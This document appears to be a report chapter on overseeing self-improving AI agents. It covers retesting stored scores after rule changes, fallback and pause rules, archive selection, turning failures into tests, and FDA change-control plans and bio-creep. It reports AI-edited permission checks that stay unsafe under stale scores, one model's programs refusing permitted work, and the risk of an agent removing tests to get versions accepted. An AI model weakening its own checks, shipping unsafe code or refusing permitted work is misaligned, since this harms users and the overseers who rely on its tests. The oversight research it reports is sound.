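Suppose the agent finally writes a permission check that stores its answers and works. The check saves a change number with each answer, and this number goes up whenever someone edits the user's account or the file. At the next request, the check quickly compares the saved number with the current one and repeats the four look-ups only if they differ. It refuses a user whom the administrator has just suspended, and it passes every test. Some months later, the administrator introduces a new kind of suspension that covers a whole department. Suspending a department doesn't alter anyone's change number, so the check keeps letting those users in, even though its code hasn't changed and its recorded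 test score is still perfect.

### Scores from before a change of rules

*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* reports experiments with almost exactly this fault. Language models repeatedly edited small programs that check permissions before acting, with instructions to make the programs more efficient without breaking any part of the policy. Each series of edits began with a correct program that looked up the current permission at each request.

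In one set of 72 histories, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 Coder edited the programs for four rounds, with the full test suite in force from the start. The researchers then added a rule that made a permission also depend on another grant further up a chain, or on the classification of the requested resource. Neither affected the local version number that a program could use to check its stored answers. Under the new rule, 22 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 24 programs were unsafe. Claude's programs tended to refuse permitted work instead, while Qwen's stayed correct, as did all 72 original programs.

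The time that unsafe programs stayed in use depended on how the system chose what to run. When it kept editing the current program and tested the results under the new rule, the unsafe programs were gone after one round. When it chose from an archive using scores recorded under the old rule, all 22 histories were still running an unsafe program six rounds later. That number stayed at 22 when the system retested only the programs it was about to edit, but fell to zero when it retested the programs it was about to run.

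The researchers then tried the archive and selection code of two existing systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. This gave 48 new histories, in which the new rule arrived after the eighth edit. With stored scores, 22 histories settled on an unsafe program and kept it until the hundredth edit, although each of their archives held a correct one. In one of them, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108 but would have scored zero under the new rule. The archive already held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, and rescoring selected the one from the thirteenth before the model had written any new code.

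The table compares 40 further edits with and without rescoring. The independent tests combine events in ways the original suite does not, such as longer chains of grants and requests that interrupt each other.

| 48 histories after 60 edits | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored scores | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
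| Rescored | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

One of the three remaining unsafe programs stored a separate answer for each request but only a single version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the number, and the program then treated its old answer to request B as current. Rescoring couldn't expose this because the original suite never interleaved two requests in this order. New faults also kept appearing. In one longer history, where selection always used the current tests, the selected program was correct at edit 20, unsafe at 63, correct at 68 and unsafe again at 93, with different code each time.

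The histories show that a search can keep choosing a faulty program as long as nobody updates the program's score. They don't show how often rule changes break real agents, because the tasks are small and constructed, and the researchers introduced the new rule on purpose.

Retesting was cheap here. In the 72 histories, it raised the number of test runs by 23%. For a large archive of agents whose tests take hours, it can be very expensive. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, limit this expense in a system that replaces its own evaluator from time to time. Each stored result lists the evaluators it depended on. When one of them changes, the system deletes only the results that depended on it, and it rescores an old version only when the search returns to that version. The system also spaces the replacements further and further apart. If each comes after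 ρ times as many evaluations as the last, then over B evaluations it rescores at most

ρB / (ρ − 1)

results. With ρ = 2 and 1,000 evaluations, that is 2,000 results, against about 500,000 if the system rescored everything after each evaluation.

Retesting against a new safety rule can't wait for such a schedule, but only the running version and its possible replacements need to be retested immediately. Other archived versions can be retested when the search needs them. Some retests are worth doing even when no rule has changed, such as the occasional run with a longer time limit that Moser and colleagues suggest.

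### When every version fails

Most systems respond to a failed candidate by keeping its predecessor. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026), for example, keeps the current version whenever the new one fails its structural and operational checks. This is sensible while the predecessor still passes the tests. If it fails too, rejecting every candidate leaves a program in use that is known to be faulty.

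This happened repeatedly in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, even when the policy never changed. In 346 rounds of one follow-up experiment, the full test suite rejected the running program and both candidates, and the unsafe program kept running. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen3 Coder, and they came from only nine starting programs, so the count reflects a few failures repeated many times.

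A direct comparison tested two rules for when every candidate is rejected, either keeping the current version or falling back to the first version in the history. It started from 42 programs that had already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each wrote two candidates for every program, and both candidates failed in six of GPT's cases and eight of Claude's. In all 14 cases, keeping the current version left an unsafe program running, while falling back to the first version restored safety. This was expected, since the researchers had made sure that the first version was correct. The result is useful mainly because the programs, candidates and test results were identical under both rules, so the difference came entirely from which version each rule chose to run.

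An administrator can't assume that an old version, even the first, is still correct. When the rule changed in each of the 72 histories, the researchers picked the program that had most recently passed the complete old suite. Under the new rule, 20 of these programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. A fallback therefore has to pass the current tests before it runs.

In a further 24 histories, a new requirement for a receipt invalidated every existing program, including the first. The researchers compared running the failed program during repair with pausing until some version passed. The model produced a passing program in the first round in 23 histories and needed two rounds in the other. In that one history, pausing stopped work for one round and prevented one round of unsafe actions.

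For the permission check, pausing means refusing every request until a version passes, which is inconvenient but does little lasting harm. A program that controls moving machinery may not always be able to stop safely, so its operators need to prepare a simple fallback in advance.

Protection of this kind reduced efficiency somewhat. Over 288 histories covering four kinds of task, one rule fell back to an earlier version only if that version passed the current tests. It ended with a fully correct program every time and cut running costs by 43.5% on average. A rule that started with fewer tests and always kept the current version after a rejection cut running costs by 60.9%, but only 193 of its 288 final programs were fully correct, and some of its savings came from skipping necessary checks. These figures exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled one batch of work, the tests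 cost more than the improvements saved. With 100 batches per version, the total cost, including testing, was about 35% lower than leaving the programs unchanged.

### Which version to edit next

While a fallback runs, the agent can keep working on a repair, and it doesn't have to start from the running version. The researchers gave the same 42 failed programs back to the three weaker models that had produced them, for six rounds of repair. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the first version. With less detailed test feedback, the numbers were 20 and four.

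The stronger models hardly needed this help. GPT-5.6 Sol repaired all 42 programs whether it started from the failed program or the first version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only once, when it started from the failed program. A weak editor may have trouble finding what a faulty program leaves out. One program that stored users' consent checked its scope, expiry date and remaining uses, but not whether anything had changed since the user consented. Adding one comparison fixed it. An editor that returns to the first version doesn't have to find the omission, but it loses later improvements, so this method is better for recovering from a failure than for making routine changes.

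When nothing has failed and the aim is a better agent, the version with the highest score may not be the best one to edit. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that this score is a poor guide to how well a version's descendants will do. In completed searches, the scores that two earlier systems used to choose a version had a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.44 with the best result among its descendants, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

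The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates a version by its whole family:

tests passed by the version and all its descendants / tests taken by them

Suppose version A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three children solve 20, 22 and 18. Its rating is 90/240, or 37.5%. Version B solves only 24, but its children solve 30, 31 and 29, so its rating is 114/240, or 47.5%. A greedy rule would edit A, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Weighted by the number of tests, the correlation between this rating and the best descendant's result was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. Wang and colleagues left out the branch that contained the best descendant, to avoid predicting a result from itself.

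The benefit to the final agent was small. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. On 60 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro, Ren and colleagues measured 88.3% and 86.7%, a difference of one task. The difference in computing time was clearer, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine used less than half as much on the SWE-bench tasks.

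Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in *Beneath the Surface*. They ran four self-improvement methods with two scaffolds on two benchmarks, divided the sixteen resulting agents into four groups of four, and had each agent produce three new versions by the same procedure. The highest-scoring agent did not yield the largest average improvement in any group. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because if scores were unrelated to later improvement, the top agent would miss first place in all four groups about a third of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). An agent whose score is high partly by luck also has less room to improve on it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's correlations don't have that second problem, because they concern the best score a family reaches rather than the gain.

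These results favour keeping versions that a strict rule would discard. The archives in the Darwin Gödel Machine and *RSI-Opt* (2026) both keep versions that score below their parents. In *Beneath the Surface*, a rule that required a higher average and few regressions kept the best candidate in only six of sixteen collections. The methods' own rules, most of which admit anything that completes its evaluation, kept it in fifteen. An administrator can combine a permissive archive with a strict acceptance rule by letting the agent edit any stored version but run only those that pass the current tests.

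### Tasks lost along the way

Each of the sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* solved between one and fifteen tasks that its starting version had not, and failed between two and ten that its starting version had solved. Each agent attempted 97 banking tasks or 89 command-line tasks eight times, and a task counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once. One agent gained thirteen banking tasks and lost ten, while its average success rate on the banking tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%.

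Chance accounts for some of this turnover. An agent with a 5% chance of solving a task will solve it at least once in about a third of batches of eight attempts, so two batches from the same agent would differ on whether the task was solved 45% of the time. Other losses look like real changes in behaviour. The starting agent succeeded at one task involving disputes in seven of eight attempts, while one evolved agent did so only once. In the failed attempt the researchers examined, it filed the disputes with the wrong date.

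Small tolerated losses can add up over many updates, and an occasional comparison with the first version shows the total. The Success-Story Algorithm, a 1990s method described in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, automates this kind of check on past changes. At each checkpoint, it undoes recent changes that have not led to more reward per unit of time. This can remove a change that looked good at first, but only if its harm lowers the reward.

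### Turning failures into tests

When a version fails in use, the failure can become a test for all later versions. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) automate this in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. After a failure, their system saves the session, and the agent writes itself a new rule of behaviour. A program outside the agent's control then replays up to three failed sessions and up to two containing behaviour that had worked. The rule stays only if it improves at least one failed session by a set margin and makes nothing measurably worse.

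Replay led to 383 rejections. In 211 of these, the new rule improved the failure that had prompted it but damaged something else. Testing each repair only on its own failure would have let all 211 through. Some of the damage may be random variation, because the agents don't behave identically each time. But with only two protected sessions, the system probably missed other damage.

Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent scored 0.017 higher than the same agent without rules in the first quarter of the tasks, but 0.016 lower in the last quarter. Long instructions may have distracted it, or some rules may have conflicted. Only one of the five runs with such records showed a clear decline, so the harm seems possible, but we can't estimate how often it happens.

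The system had a safeguard for this situation, which retested all active rules on all saved sessions, but it was not designed to catch this kind of decline. The saved sessions came only from earlier failures, whereas the decline was spread over ordinary tasks. The safeguard flagged only drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, and the average loss was smaller. Replaying an old session may also fail to reproduce which rules the agent would look up in live use. A collection of past failures therefore also needs a sample of ordinary tasks.

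To test the department suspension, the administrator could reuse the three-event log that exposed the first version with stored answers, but suspend the user's department between the two requests. Variants with two users or two files would also catch programs that mix up their stored answers. If the agent has seen the original failure, that test can no longer be held out, but a variant the agent hasn't seen still can.

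Every new test makes the old scores incomplete, because nobody knows whether the stored versions would pass it. Adding a test therefore calls for the same retesting as changing a rule.

A change of policy can also make an old test wrong. Suppose a test requires the check to admit a user whose own account is in order but whose department has been suspended. If the new policy refuses such users, the test will reject every correct candidate, so the administrator has to remove it. But removing tests is the easiest way to get a bad version accepted, so the agent shouldn't be able to remove them. Tayebati and colleagues keep a record of the case and the improvement that justified each accepted rule. A similar record for a retired test would list the person who retired it, the policy change that made it wrong and the versions that fail it.

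### A procedure for the administrator

1. After any change to the policy, the tests or the evaluator, mark every score that depended on the old version as out of date. Retest the running version at once, and any other version before it runs. If the acceptance rule has an error budget, choosing a replacement from the archive counts as a new attempt.
2. Keep at least one fallback that passes the current tests, preferably a simple one such as the check that looks up all four facts at every request. Switch to it as soon as the running version fails, without waiting for a repair.
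3. If no version passes, pause. The permission check then refuses everyone, and the administrator handles urgent requests by hand.
4. Turn the failure into a test, take the expected result from the policy, and add variants that the agent hasn't seen. Let the agent work on a repair from the failed version or from a simpler one, and run the whole suite on the result.
5. Retire a test only when the policy no longer requires what it checks. Record who decided this and why, and keep the old test so that someone can restore it.

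## Having future changes approved in advance: medical devices

An administrator can draw up this kind of procedure alone, but a company that sells medical software in the United States needs a regulator to approve it. Historically, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and the company had to apply again for each significant change. The FDA now also accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan together with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again.

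Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with a plan FDA has approved or cleared. FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan for an AI-enabled device should contain. The guidance isn't binding, but a company that departs from its authorised plan may be selling the device illegally, and FDA can seek a court order or seize the product.

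### What a plan contains

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the device should then have. The company also has to specify whether a person or the software itself will put the change into effect, and whether all devices will get the same change.
- The modification protocol covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes pass marks that the company sets in advance.
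- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together.

The FDA recommends testing the whole device after each change and comparing it with both the original device and the last modified version. The tests should cover whatever the change is meant to improve and anything else it might affect. Developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from different sites than the training data. A company that plans to reuse its test data should explain how it will stop developers from learning too much about that data.

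If a version fails a test, the company records the failure and doesn't release the version. But it may repeat the test if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. A repeat is reasonable after an equipment fault, but each one gives a bad version another chance to pass.

### A patient monitor, from plan to update

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is an intensive care program that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain the program's model on more data to reduce false alarms. In the plan, it promises that the reduction will be significant and that the model's sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) will stay within a set margin of the original device's.

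The guidance does not set the figures, so suppose the original detects 90% of episodes and the margin is 2 points. The company collects the data, retrains the model and tests it by the methods in the protocol. The test has to rule out a sensitivity below 88%. A measured sensitivity of 89% is not enough if the range of uncertainty extends down to 87%.

In the example, the new model passes, so the company updates the labelling, informs users, records the change and releases the new version without applying to the FDA.

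In another version of the story, retraining leaves the false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new application to add this use to the product's official description, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

A company may also need a new application for a change that is in the plan. In an example about ventilator settings, the company retrains its model for a particular group of patients, as planned, but must apply again because it has to use a different source of correct answers from the one in the protocol.

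A company can move a program that analyses skin lesions to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. It must submit a new application before the program can use heat-sensing cameras or give its results directly to patients. Changes to the plan itself generally require a new application too, so the company can't lower its own pass marks without approval.

### How things stand in 2026

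Most AI-enabled devices don't have such a plan. Of the 168 that FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Research covering 2023 to 2025, described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, also found that most manufacturers were not using plans. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* counts twelve authorisations in the second quarter of 2026 that referred to a plan. In one of these, FDA had already cleared the plan with an earlier application.

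FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways*. The counts of plans cover separate periods and don't give a total, but they suggest that only a small share of these devices have a plan.

Interest in the plans is nevertheless growing. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for them. A plan can also save a lot of time, since the usual type of application took a median of 170.5 days in that quarter, according to Innolitics.

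At least one company has used its plan for a real update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a new version of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to reach the targets set for the original device. The company also compared it with the previous version on subgroups of patients to confirm that the new version was not worse by more than an allowed margin.

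The guidance also covers devices that change automatically, without a person's review or decision. FDA will consider plans for such changes and suggests that companies set boundaries on them. The counts above don't show whether FDA has authorised any device on the market to change itself this way. In the guidance's examples, the manufacturer tests each new version before releasing it.

### How small permitted losses add up

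The comparison with the original device guards against what statisticians call bio-creep in drug trials. A trial may only have to show that a new drug is not worse than the current one by more than a set margin. If the new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, the standard can fall a little each time. Similarly, if each version of a program may be one point worse than the last, the program can lose ten points over ten approvals without breaking any rule.

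Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for medical software. They judged each model by its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). A new model was acceptable if neither figure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

In one simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse than the current one on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the two measures swapping at each update. Every proposal was therefore acceptable compared with its predecessor. But both scores were 1.25 points below the original model's after two updates, and 6.25 points below after ten. Comparing proposals with the original reveals the decline at the second update, because neither score is then higher than the original's.

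If the tests are accurate, a 5-point margin against the original limits the total loss to 5 points, however many updates there are. The same margin against the predecessor allows a further loss of up to 5 points with each update.

Comparing updates with the original does little to protect later gains, though. Suppose the original scores 70% and a series of updates raises the score to 80%. If each new update may score up to 1 point below the original and its predecessor, the score could still fall from 80% to 69% in eleven updates. If no update may score more than 1 point below any approved version, the score could never fall below 79%. FDA also asks companies how they will compare a new version with "previously validated versions", which leaves room for this stricter test.

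### Two rules against bio-creep

Feng and colleagues propose two rules that compare each new model with every approved one in turn, starting with the oldest and stopping if the new model fails a comparison. Since a model must pass every comparison, the extra ones don't increase the chance of approving a bad model.

The count rule limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of time. Each test uses part of an error budget, and that part becomes available again once the test falls outside the window. The ratio rule limits bad approvals relative to the number of "benchmarks", approved models that have proved better than the previous benchmark. Each new benchmark adds to the budget. Ordinary approvals don't, because otherwise a company could build up its budget by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

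Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. This table gives the average sensitivity of the final model in two of them:

| Approval rule | Proposals steadily worsen | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with predecessor | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Count rule | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Ratio rule | 77.7% | 79.9% |

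Comparing only with the predecessor lost about 7 points when the proposals steadily worsened. Comparing only with the original lost some of the earlier gains when the proposals declined. The two rules that used every approved version came close to the best result in both simulations.

The main drawback of strict rules is delay. In another simulation, the company retrained its model as more data arrived, and every rule that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of 95% to 96%. But average sensitivity over the whole run was 92.2% when the company released every update untested, about 84% under the two simpler comparisons and 82.5% under the count and ratio rules. Testing of any kind therefore lowered average sensitivity by about 8 to 10 points in this simulation. Feng and colleagues consider the loss from their rules small, which is fair in comparison with the simpler tests but not with untested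 release.

When each proposal was a large improvement, the average was 79.0% without testing, 77.1% with the predecessor comparison and 75.7% under the ratio rule. The paper's text reports a 4-point gap between the final models under the last two rules, but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

The guarantees assume that patients and data stay much the same. In a simulation where the models' relative performance kept changing, the count rule ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model without updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), therefore studies approval rules for changing conditions.

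Even under stable conditions, the count and ratio rules can't limit errors indefinitely without giving up many improvements. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review a device thoroughly every couple of years and leave the decisions in between to an automatic rule.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also exempts some planned changes. A provider must show that a high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the initial assessment.

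The Act gives far less detail than FDA's guidance on how to test such changes. For many kinds of high-risk system, the provider also does the assessment itself, whereas FDA reviews every plan.

### When the system invents its own changes

The administrator could write a similar plan for the agent that edits its permission check. The plan might let the agent reword error messages and run the look-ups in parallel, provided that the check passes every test and is never more than 5% slower than the original. If each version were compared only with the one before it, ten updates could make the check 63% slower (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

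Bio-creep of this kind can happen only if the test allows a margin for changes to be slightly worse. Wu and colleagues call the work on medical software a primary antecedent of their Statistical Gödel Machines, which allow no such margin because every accepted change must show a gain.

A harder problem is that FDA's plans only work if the company can describe a change before making it. The guidance recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes. An agent that searches for changes may propose one nobody had considered, such as storing the answers to permission checks. The administrator could cover such changes by describing only the result, such as "any edit that makes the check faster", but that would also allow the faulty store.

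Feng and colleagues' rules allow any kind of proposal, without needing a description, and judge it only by its measured performance, so they protect only what someone has chosen to measure. An administrator could combine the two approaches by letting the agent adopt listed changes that pass the tests and sending everything else to a person, as with the patient monitor's unexpected ability. This may give the reviewer a lot of work. If half of AIDE²'s proposals had been off the list, someone would have had to review about six a day.

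Getting enough fresh test data is another difficulty. Feng and colleagues test each model only on data collected after the company proposes it. A hospital sees new patients every day, but an agent that proposes a dozen changes a day may not receive enough new requests to test every change.

Finally, a company has a reason to follow its plan because it risks losing its product if it doesn't. The administrator can't count on a legal penalty to deter an agent, so the administrator has to enforce the plan by restricting what the agent can edit and release.
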